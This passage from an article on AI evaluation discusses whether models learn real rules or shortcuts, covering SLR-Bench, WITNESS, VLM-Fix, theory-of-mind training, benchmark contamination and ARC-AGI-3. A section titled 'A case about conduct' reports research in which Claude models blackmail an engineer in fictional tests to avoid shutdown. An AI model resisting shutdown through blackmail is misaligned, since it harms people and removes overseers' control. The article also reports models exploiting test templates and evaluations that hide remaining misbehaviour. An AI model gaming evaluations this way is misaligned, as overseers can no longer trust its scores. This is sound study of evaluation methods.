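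On SLR-Bench, the risk of a wrong rule that fits by chance depends on the level. Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *ReaComp*, used coding agents to write programs that search for rules, and they calculated how many candidate rules such a program would have to consider. With up to four conditions per rule, there are 5,035 candidates at level 10 and 251,175 at level 20. Suppose a candidate has nothing to do with the hidden rule, and the trains are independent. Its chance of labelling all n trains correctly, when half go each way, is at most

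(1/2)ⁿ.

Level 10 has 12 trains, so an unrelated candidate has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of fitting them all, and about one such candidate could be expected to fit. Level 20 has 32 trains, and the expected number drops below 0.0001.

Candidates closely related to the hidden rule are harder to reject. Removing one condition from a hidden rule with five leaves a shorter rule that still accepts every eastbound train. It misclassifies only westbound trains that meet the other four conditions, and 16 randomly generated westbound trains may not include one. The incomplete rule then passes both checks, even at level 20.

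Naik and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. The answers the benchmark accepted, from both language models and search programs, averaged 0.35 to 1.1 fewer conditions than the hidden rules. Naik and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter "equivalent" forms of the same rule, and some of the answers may well be equivalent. But the checker tests only whether an answer correctly labels the trains in the problem. Although Naik and colleagues describe the search as covering rules of up to four conditions, one of their programs passed 49% of the 100 problems whose hidden rule has five. AIML-TUDA's leaderboard describes its accuracy figure as the share of problems with a "genuine, correct rule", which is more than the renaming check can show.

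*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measures how often an answer that fits the examples fails on new cases. Each problem contains several small "worlds" of objects with properties and relations, and labels mark the objects that belong to a concept defined by a hidden formula. The model writes its own logical formula for the concept. Formulas cannot name individual objects, so any formula that fits the given worlds would also pass a renaming check. Batzoglou then generated five new worlds per problem and compared the labels from each model-written formula with those from the hidden one.

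Among GPT-5.4's formulas that fitted all the given worlds, those at most one symbol longer than the hidden formula gave exactly the right labels in 92.6% of the new worlds, compared with 24.8% for longer formulas. Long formulas tended to split the evidence into special cases, much as a list of descriptions does. Differences in problem difficulty do not fully explain the gap. When one model solved a problem with a compact formula and another solved the same problem with a much longer one, the compact formulas were right in 86.9% of the new worlds and the long ones in 12.5%.

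Checking a rule's length alone is still a poor substitute for testing it on new cases. In INDUCTION, failed answers were mostly too long, while on SLR-Bench the concern is answers that are too short. *ABD* (2026) reports a similar problem in a task where models state exceptions to a default rule. Only 28.5% of GPT-5.4's rules that were valid in the given worlds remained valid in new ones.

Fresh trains with new names would expose both a list of names and a wrong rule, but a failure after renaming is easier to interpret. Only the names have changed, so the answer must depend on them. An answer that fails on fresh trains may be a shortcut, or it may be a reasonable response to examples that fit several rules. The second possibility arises in another part of INDUCTION, where the evidence often does not single out the hidden concept. Even GPT-5.4's compact formulas were right in only 12.1% of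 the new worlds there, although the model had solved 79% of the problems as given. An evaluator can use renaming to identify lists of names, then check that the examples determine the rule before testing the remaining answers on fresh trains.

Even fresh trains cannot distinguish a rule that the model worked out from one that it stored during training. That takes held-out rules.

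## Does training on some rules improve performance on others?

Training on some rules sometimes improves performance on others, depending partly on how many rules the training includes. Researchers first measured this with small transformers trained from scratch, because they could count the training rules exactly and calculate what a model that had only memorized them would answer. Experiments on full-size language models are harder to interpret. The experiments below vary the rules, which the two-checker experiment kept fixed while varying the reward.

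### How many training rules are enough?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used problems in which the rule is a hidden list of eight weights, w. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers, x, and a target, y, where

y = w · x + noise.

The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The model has to predict the target for a new x. The researchers drew a fixed number of weight lists at random, trained a transformer on only those lists, and tested it on the same lists and on newly drawn ones.

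They compared the transformer with two reference predictors. One knows the training rules and assumes that every problem uses one of them. For each training rule it adds up the squared errors on the examples, E, and gives the rule a weight proportional to

exp(−E / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise (0.25 here). Its estimate of w is the weighted average of the training rules, and no predictor can beat it on those rules. The other predictor, ridge regression, assumes that any w is possible, though very large weights are unlikely. It estimates

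w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the example inputs, y the example targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression makes no use of the training rules, and no predictor can beat it on average on newly drawn ones.

A version with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose training covered only the rules y = x and y = 3x, and a new problem follows y = 5x, with examples x = 1, y = 5 and x = 2, y = 10. Neither training rule fits, but 3x is closer, so the first predictor relies almost entirely on 3x and predicts 9 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 25 / 5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts 14.3, close to the right answer of 15.

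With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, doing as well as possible on the training rules and badly on new ones. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768) by giving the model more training without adding rules. Below the threshold, the extra training brought the model's predictions closer to those of the first predictor, while above it, the extra training made the model better at rules outside the training set.

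Above the threshold, this ability made the transformer slightly worse on the training rules than it would have been if it had assumed that no others existed. The researchers also built a version of the first predictor that treats each stored rule as approximate, and tuned how approximate to suit new rules. The transformer still beat this version, which suggests that it had not simply stored the training rules imprecisely.

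The threshold depends on model size, so evaluators cannot carry it over to other models. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, and a smaller transformer needed only 2¹¹ to 2¹² rules. A larger network can store more rules, so this result fits the argument by Yin and colleagues that storing rules may be simpler for a model when it has few to learn.

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found a similar change with rules of the form

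z = ax + by mod 29,

where "mod 29" means the remainder after division by 29. If a is 2 and b is 3, then x = 5 and y = 7 give 31, which becomes 2. There are 841 such rules, one for each pair of a and b. The model sees up to 32 worked examples and never sees a or b.

A six-layer transformer began to solve unseen rules when it was trained on at least 256 of the 841 rules, and its accuracy on the training rules fell at the same time. He and colleagues attribute this to a change of method: with few training rules, the model matches the examples to a stored rule, but with many, it can't store them all and has to work out a and b from the examples.

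However, these held-out rules are fairly close to the training rules. The researchers chose training rules in sets of four that form rectangles in the grid of possible pairs. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), which uses the same kind of task, says a similar scheme is meant to let the model build on structure it has already learned. With 256 training rules, nearly every value of a and of b would have appeared in some training rule, so an unseen pair is more like a new combination of familiar values than a new primitive.

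In the six-layer model with 256 training rules, success on unseen rules also rose during training and then fell. A four-layer model kept much of this ability, while a two-layer model with the same 256 rules ended training without it. Measuring H only at the end of training would have missed that an earlier checkpoint of the six-layer model could solve unseen rules.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later reported the same pattern in several other kinds of task, where models generalised only temporarily if the number of training tasks was moderate. Models trained on few tasks memorised immediately, while those trained on many often kept generalising throughout training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical number of tasks above which a model never falls back on memorising.

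The choice of rules matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the training rules were spread over the space of possible rules. Models trained on a narrow range solved new problems only within that range, while models trained on a wide enough range solved problems from the whole space. A model may therefore learn less from thousands of near-identical rules than from a smaller, more varied set. The threshold seems fairly robust. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it remained when the training tasks had more structure, and that it did not depend on the choice of test tasks.

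### Training on 22 games

A pretrained language model already knows many rules, so the thresholds for small transformers are a poor guide to how many more it needs. In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on only 22 games and tested it on other games.

In each game, the model draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and they stay the same from level to level while the boards change. The model receives the board as text and can move, submit its path or start again. When a path breaks a rule, the game highlights the cells responsible. Unlike the train puzzles, where the examples are fixed, these games require the model to choose its own experiments.

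| Set | Games | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 22 | 8 from the 2016 video game *The Witness*, 14 generated |
| Validation: compositions | 4 | New combinations of trained primitives |
| Validation: primitives | 4 | Primitives absent from training |
| Private test | 17 | Generated rules absent from training |

The rules of *The Witness* are publicly documented, so the model's pretraining data may have included them. Ning and colleagues checked that each generated rule differed from those already in their collection, but this does not show that the rule was new to the model.

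The researchers guarded against unintended solutions more carefully than most. For every generated rule, two independently written programs had to agree on which paths were valid, and removing the rule had to make more paths valid. They then chose levels where the rule and a list of plausible wrong rules accepted different paths. They discarded any level that simple strategies could solve without the rule, or that random play solved too often. About 97% of candidate levels failed these filters. Finally, a separate language model played each game without being told the rule, to check that a player could discover it.

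The score rewards solving a level in few actions. Each solved level earns

min[(human actions / model actions)², 1.15],

and an unsolved level earns 0. "Human actions" is the average number that people used when they solved the level without knowing the rule. The main score covers the first five levels. Level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on up to level 5, and the total is divided by 15 and expressed out of 100. A further cap stops fast play on one level from making up for failure on another.

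Suppose people needed 20 actions on each of the first two levels. A model that solves them in 20 and 40 actions, then fails level 3, scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.1, or 10 out of 100. A model that solves only the first level scores at most 6.7, however few actions it takes.

The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, for 30 rounds. It earned 1 point per solved level and a half-point bonus for finishing a game, minus a small penalty for each call to the model. It got no points for stating a rule correctly. The researchers chose a checkpoint based on its performance on the validation games, then tested it on the private games.

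The score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, so ΔH is 3.3 points. Over five runs of each game, with 20 levels per game, the number of solved levels rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700, or about 0.65 extra levels per run. This is a real gain on rules absent from the training, but a small one. A model would score more than 5.4 by playing level 1 perfectly and failing every later level. The 1,700 levels also come from only 17 games, so a few games could account for much of the gain.

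The model played these games with its extended reasoning mode switched off. With reasoning at its highest setting, the untrained model scored 6.4 and solved 112 levels. Long reasoning seems to have helped about as much as training did, though the comparison is imprecise because the two set-ups differ in other ways. It is still unknown whether training would improve performance on these games for a model that already reasons at length. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 18 models tested, at 36.4, and solved 24% of the levels.

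Scores also rose on both halves of the validation set. Scores on the games with new primitives started near zero and ended close to those on the games with new compositions. If training had only taught the model the primitives it practised, scores on the new compositions should have risen far more. The evidence is limited because each half has only four games. The researchers also used these games to choose the checkpoint, which favours checkpoints that happened to do well on them, but this bias does not affect the private games.

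The gain was larger on the training rules. Four of the training games have a second set of levels that the model did not practise. After 10 rounds, the average number of levels completed per run on these sets had risen from about 2.0 to 4.0, roughly three times the gain on the private games. This comparison is very rough because one game contributed well over half of the rise, and each second set appears to replace only two to six of the original levels. By round 30, the average had dropped back to about 3.2, so more training on the same games did not keep improving results, even under those games' own rules.

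The same training did not help Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model. Its reward did not improve even on the training games. Since the model did not learn from the games under this set-up, the result leaves open whether any gains would have carried over to other rules.

### Better at finding rules, or at acting on them?

To separate finding a rule from planning a path that obeys it, Ning and colleagues measured rule-given scores with rule cards, which state a game's rules plainly in the prompt. As a control, they tried a text of the same length that explained what each action does and gave general advice but did not reveal the rules.

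| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card | Runs that solved all five levels with the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after 10 rounds | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 40 of 40 |

These scores are for the eight validation games, so the untrained model starts at 8.0 rather than the 2.1 it scores on the private games.

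Opus 5, an Anthropic model, played almost perfectly when given the rules, so its main difficulty without them was finding them. The untrained Qwen model scored only 1.0 point higher with the rules than with general advice, so it would have done badly even if it had found every rule.

Training raised the rule-given score by 37.6 points, from 10.1 to 47.7, and the score without any extra text by 7.9. Most of the measured improvement was therefore in acting on rules. The true improvement in acting may be larger still, because when the trained model was given the card, it used up its output limit before writing a plan in 57% of calls, and the program then made a random move for it. The untrained model reached the limit before writing a plan in 1% of calls.

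Getting better at acting on rules could even explain the whole 7.9-point gain in games played without the card. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model finds the rule in a quarter of these games both before and after training, and plays those games as well as it does with a card. Their contribution to its average score would rise from about 2.5 points to about 12. This rise of about 9.5 points is larger than the actual gain, even though the model would be no better at finding rules.

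There is some evidence that finding improved too. Ning and colleagues tested the model after 20 rounds on four outside benchmarks, this time with extended reasoning switched on:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Decoding messages in invented ciphers | +4.8 points |
| PhysGym | Discovering physical laws through experiments | +3.4 points |
| WILT | Share of wrong hypotheses ruled out by the first five experiments | +2.3 points |
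| Failing-to-Falsify | How often the model chooses tests that could refute its own hypothesis | +6.1 points |

The average gain was 4.1 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.2. None of these benchmarks involves drawing a path on a grid, so better play in the games cannot directly account for the gains. WILT is the most informative about finding rules, because it scores the choice of experiments and requires no skill at applying the rule afterwards. Its gain is small, but the interval excludes zero. Failing-to-Falsify also concerns how the model tests its hypotheses, but its interval includes zero. CipherBank shows a clear gain, but it requires both working out the cipher and applying it without error.

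To train hypothesis-forming more directly, the researchers also tried a variant that gave a call to the model extra credit if it proposed a rule that the model still accepted at the end of a successful game. This worked no better than giving every call in a game the same credit, possibly because a wrong rule can survive a whole game. After 20 rounds, the extra-credit variant scored 13.1 without extra text and 48.4 with the card, much like the version in the table.

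A useful control would be a second copy trained on the same 22 games with the rule cards in its prompt. That copy would practise acting on rules but would have little need to find them. If it matched the original on the private games without cards, the skill that transferred would be acting on rules. Without this control, the experiment is good evidence that training on some rules helps a model use others, but weaker evidence that it helps a model discover them.

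### Gains that stayed with the training data

Training can also make a model worse at a rule it did not practise. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) shows this with VLM-Fix, a test for models that read both images and text. The model sees the final board of a simple game such as tic-tac-toe, and the prompt states how to decide the winner. Three in a row wins under the standard rule and loses under the inverse rule. The boards are the same under both rules, so any difference in score comes from how the model handles the rule.

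Fourteen models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the inverse ones, where guessing gives 50%. When the prompt replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up words, the averages were 65.4% and 63.1%. The familiar words evidently made the inverse rule much harder to follow.

Alam then trained two small open models on 8,192 questions that used only one of the two rules. Accuracy rose on new boards under the trained rule but fell below the untrained model's under the opposite rule. This happened both when the models learned to imitate correct answers and under RLVR, though accuracy under the opposite rule fell less with RLVR.

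The question has two possible answers, and the inverse rule swaps them. A model that ignores the prompt and always applies the standard rule therefore has two linked scores. If its accuracy under the standard rule is a, its accuracy under the inverse rule is

1 − a.

A model that always applies the trained rule and reads 90% of boards correctly scores 90% on that rule and 10% on the opposite rule. If it gets better at reading boards, the first score rises and the second falls. A drop on the opposite rule could therefore come from better vision, a stronger habit of applying the trained rule, or both.

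Training could produce that habit if every question uses the same rule, because the sentence that states the rule never affects the answer and the model can ignore it without losing accuracy. When Alam trained on both rules in two of the games, accuracy improved under both rules in the other two. This training set also had 8,192 questions, so the benefit did not come from more data. The same board now had different right answers depending on the prompt, which gave the same protection as shuffled labels did in the systems Yin and colleagues studied.

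VLM-Fix gives the model the rule, so it tests whether training makes the model stop reading rules, not whether the model can induce them. It still points to a risk of training on a narrow set of rules: if they all agree on some point, the model can learn to treat that point as fixed.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, found large gains that mostly did not carry over. "Theory of mind" means working out what other people believe, such as where a character thinks an object is after someone moved it while that character was out of the room. Sarangi and Salam used RLVR to train a 7-billion-parameter model on seven mixtures of three sets of such questions, and kept a fourth set, OpenToM, for testing.

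On FANToM, one of the three, accuracy rose from 27.0% to 91.5% after training on that set alone. On ExploreToM, it rose from 57.5% to 85.1%. On OpenToM, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, against 59.2% for the untrained model. With 600 OpenToM questions, the standard error is about 2 points even if the questions are independent, so none of the trained versions clearly differs from the untrained model. In the notation used earlier, ΔT was as high as 64.5 points, while ΔH stayed around zero.

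What the model had learned evidently depended on the form of the question, so new stories do not fully explain the failure. FANToM also has questions about the same kind of conversation that require a list of the characters who know something. The untrained model scored 43.0% on these, and the best trained version scored 45.9%.

One result looks like excellent transfer. HiToM, the third training set, has questions of several orders. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the apple is, and a second-order question asks where Ben thinks Anna thinks it is. A model trained on the first three orders scored 94.2% on the fourth, up from 34.2%:

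| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Second order only | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

Sarangi and Salam think the model exploited patterns in the templates that generate HiToM's stories, and the scores support this. The model did best on the longest chain, although a model that tracked beliefs step by step should find each extra step harder. Training on only second-order or only fourth-order questions also made first-order accuracy much worse, although a model that had learned to handle either should be able to handle a single belief. Nobody has identified the pattern, so there is no shortcut rate to confirm the explanation. The fourth-order questions are new compositions of old templates, so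 rewriting them in a different style would show how much of the 94.2% depends on the templates.

### Why the same kind of training helps in one place and hurts in another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A high ΔT is therefore a poor guide to ΔH, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

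They explain this by treating an answer as two steps, in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely everywhere, including on problems where they don't work. In an idealised version of their account, the chance of picking a suitable strategy for a new problem becomes

P(favoured and suitable) / P(favoured),

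where both probabilities are those of the model before training, and "favoured" means that training supports the strategy most strongly for problems like the new one.

Suppose a model tries strategy A on 20% of attempts at a new problem, B on 30% and C on 50%, and training then makes it choose only A and B, in the same ratio as before. If A and B both suit the problem, the chance of a suitable choice rises from 50% to 100%. If A and C suit it, the chance falls from 70% to 40% (0.2 / 0.5). If only C suits it, the chance falls from 50% to zero, even though the model can still carry out C.

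Cheng and colleagues also compared answers to 240 questions before and after training. The Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards, as the account predicts. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. The untrained model may have used these strategies only rarely, or they may be new.

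The account fits the results above reasonably well. In VLM-Fix, training rewards the strategy "apply the standard rule", which hurts performance under the inverse rule. In WITNESS, planning a path carefully and testing one idea at a time would help under nearly any rule, so strengthening those habits should help on new games. But nobody has measured the strategies in either experiment, so for now this is a plausible interpretation.

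### A case about conduct

The same question arises when developers train a model to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions that would serve the model's goal in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across blackmail and two other kinds of scenario.

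Training the model on about 10,000 invented scenarios much like those in the test, with the AI resisting the temptation in each, reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Rewriting the responses so that the AI also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

The training almost solved the problem as measured by the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The test scenarios are like problems made from the training rules, and the audits are like the held-out set. This analogy is loose, since good conduct is not a single rule and the audits also cover a limited range.

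In another dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, so the AI never has to act in the dilemma. Training on three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios had, and the resulting model also did best overall on the audits.

The quality of the answers also mattered a lot, so this result can't be credited to the difference in subject matter alone. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. Some of the advantage on the audits may also come from that step, since the test-like dataset used a different method to improve its answers.

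Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. It was trained on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it can remove the warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

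## How can the gap be measured when the training data are secret?

Nobody outside the company that trained a model can measure the gap directly. Kutasov and colleagues could compare test-like scenarios with unfamiliar ones because Anthropic knew what it had trained on, but outsiders don't have a record of the training data for Claude, GPT or Gemini. When one of these models solves a puzzle, an evaluator can't tell whether the puzzle's rule was a training rule or a held-out one, so the result could belong to T or to H.

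The renaming test doesn't require access to the training data, but it detects only shortcuts that depend on names. To look for other shortcuts, evaluators compare the model's performance on problems that could have been in its training data with its performance on problems that probably could not have been.

| Comparison | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| A public test and a newly written copy of it | The copy is as hard as the original. |
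| Problems published before and after the model's training cutoff | The stated cutoff covers every stage of training, and the problems have not become harder. |
| A public test set and a private one | The private problems have never reached the developer, and both sets are equally hard. |

All three comparisons sort problems rather than rules, so if the unseen problems use familiar rules, both scores measure T.

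### Copies and cutoff dates

The best-known copy is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at the data company Scale AI made it because they suspected that models had trained on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched these to the originals on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people solved.

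The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points on the new problems, and a revised version put the largest drop at 8. Models from the Phi and Mistral families tended to do worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, but the squared rank correlation was only 0.36, so memorised text explains only part of the pattern.

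A model that does as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K may still have trained on GSM8K and become good at school arithmetic. A model that had stored a method for each type of school problem would also do equally well on both sets, because GSM1k uses the same types. GSM1k could therefore reveal dependence on particular problems but not on particular rules. It is also now of little use for testing leading models, which solve nearly all problems at this level.

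Benchmark builders have since turned to tests that they keep private or regularly renew. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps adding programming problems from contests and records their publication dates, so that an evaluator can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on one website's problems from after September 2023 than on its earlier ones, while the scores of some other models stayed fairly steady. If the newer problems had just been harder, all the models should have done worse.

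Cutoff dates are less reliable than they look. A developer may state the cutoff for pretraining and then tune the model on newer material.

### The public and private games of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded. The first two versions use coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched in March 2026, uses turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. WITNESS later adopted its scoring scheme.

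The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test companies' models over the internet and reserves 55 fully private games for its competition.

At least two of the ten people who tried each game had to finish it. Beyond this shared requirement, the Foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mechanics that overlap little. A model could therefore score lower on the private games even if it had seen no public games in training.

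The Foundation gave up matched sets because it thinks they had stopped working. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles in the style of a public set, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, any private puzzle of the same kind would resemble something in the training data. The model would then do well on both sets, and its scores would differ little even though it had little need to work out anything new.

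The Foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented grids as numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but it does not show which puzzles were included or how much they raised the model's score.

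An evaluator who cannot see the training data can use a matched private set to control for difficulty, but may then fail to detect training on similar games. An unmatched set is better at exposing such training, but a lower score on it may only mean that the games are harder.

### Scores on the two sets

When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, the best semi-private score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The table below shows some later results. "Standard" and "Provider Adapter" are two harnesses, the software the Foundation uses to connect a model to the games.

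| Model | Software | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Standard | Public | 4.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | Standard | Semi-private | 1.4% |
| Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| Opus 5 | Prime Agent | Public | 95.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | Semi-private | 49.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 97.5% |
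| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |
| Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |

The figures for the last three models, from December 2026, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Only Opus 4.8 was tested on both sets with the same software, and its scores differ by 3.5 points. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the public games being easier. That is plausible, but the two scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

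Ning and colleagues cite the 95.5% result as 95%. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind it, which lets a model write and run code, keep records and delegate work to copies of itself. According to Prime Intellect's announcement, also titled *Prime Agent*, Opus 5 scored 95.0%, 95.2% and 95.5% in three runs on the public games. Neither source gives a score on the semi-private or fully private games.

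According to the paper's abstract, Prime Agent raised the ARC-AGI-3 score "from 30% to 95.5%". The lower figure appears to be the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an official score on hidden games. If so, both the software and the games changed between the two scores, and the 65-point rise does not measure the effect of either change alone. Karten and colleagues do caution that their outside reference scores don't isolate the effect of the software.

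The closest result to a private score for this system comes from a different benchmark. On the private WITNESS games, Ning and colleagues measured 68.1 for Opus 5 with Prime Agent and 30.6 for Opus 5 with their own software. The first score comes from only two runs of each game, but it suggests that Prime Agent also helps outside the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Subtracting 68.1 from the public ARC-AGI-3 score of 95.5 would not measure the gap, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than whether the games are public.

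### Separating the model from its software

The software used to run a model can change its score by more than most of the gaps discussed so far. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, on the same semi-private games at the highest reasoning effort. (The 99.9% in the table came from a lower effort setting.) An evaluator who ran public games with the adapter and private games without it could find a 36-point gap even if the two sets were equally hard.

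Comparisons between models are open to the same mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news coverage, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Astra's score used the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from retained reasoning and condensed histories.

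Those settings are available for any task, but software written for ARC-AGI-3 may have built into it what its designers learned from the public games. The Decoder reports that Chollet rejects software made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

The Foundation itself released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people but would be useless on a new game. A list of eastbound trains passes a weak checker in much the same way.

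Most agent programs are far more general than this, but a perfect score on the public games can't show how general they are. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three programs with scores of at least 99% on these games, though the Foundation does not verify these scores. *Memento 3* (2026) reports another program that cleared all 25 games in 7,518 actions, 44% of the human total. The public games can therefore no longer rank the best programs, and only private scores could show which of them rely on knowledge of the public games.

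To test this kind of tuning directly, the Foundation hired researchers to build software around three public games, then ran it on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the software and 97.1% with it. On another, it scored 0% both times. The Foundation concludes that such software does not carry over to unseen games. But neither of these games is among the three it names as the researchers' starting material, so the 97.1% looks like successful transfer. It is safer to conclude that the software helped on some new games and not on others.

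### Exposure or harder games?

If the software is the same for both sets, a lower private score may still reflect either exposure to the public games or greater difficulty of the private ones. A model whose training ended before the public games appeared can help separate the two. It cannot have trained on either set, so any difference between its scores must come from the games. The part of a newer model's difference that exposure might explain is then roughly

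(public − private, newer model) − (public − private, older model).

Suppose an older model scores 40% on the public games and 30% on the private ones, and a newer model scores 85% and 60%. The difference grows from 10 points to 25, so exposure could account for about 15 points. Like subtracting a baseline gap, this works only if harder games would lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which they don't when scores are near 0% or 100%.

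For much of the time since ARC-AGI-3 launched, scores have been close to 0% or 100%. The models available at launch scored at most 0.5% on the semi-private games, too low to serve as the older model in this calculation. The newest models score close to 100% with the Provider Adapter. Their Standard scores are farther from both extremes, between about 50% and 81%, so Standard scores for the same models on the public games would be more informative.

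Human results can again serve as a control. The scoring already compares the number of actions each model takes with the number people take, which corrects for differences in level length. But the human baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it. If two people out of ten finish one level in 40 actions and all ten finish another in 40, both levels have the same baseline, although the first is evidently harder. To correct for this, an evaluator would also need the share of people who finished each level.

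The harness's effect on scores gives some indirect evidence about leakage. If GPT-6 Astra had memorised solutions to the semi-private games, it should have been able to use many of them with the Standard harness too. Its much higher score when it could keep its earlier reasoning suggests that it worked out solutions during play. Practice on similar games could still have helped it with either harness.

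### How a private set wears out

Each test of a closed model on a private set makes the set less private, because the problems have to pass through the developer's servers. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk of leakage for its semi-private games, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the same of the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The fully private games are safer because competition entries run without internet access. But a company that keeps its model on its own servers cannot enter it under that rule, so the fully private games cannot be used to test the models whose training is most secret.

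Repeated testing on a private set can also inflate scores, even if no problem leaks. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and their scores have independent standard errors of 3 points. The highest score will be about 5.6 points above the versions' true level on average. With 100 versions, the excess is about 7.5 points. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring version has fitted the choice of model to the private set without seeing any of it. Reporting only the total score and limiting how often each developer can request it slows this.

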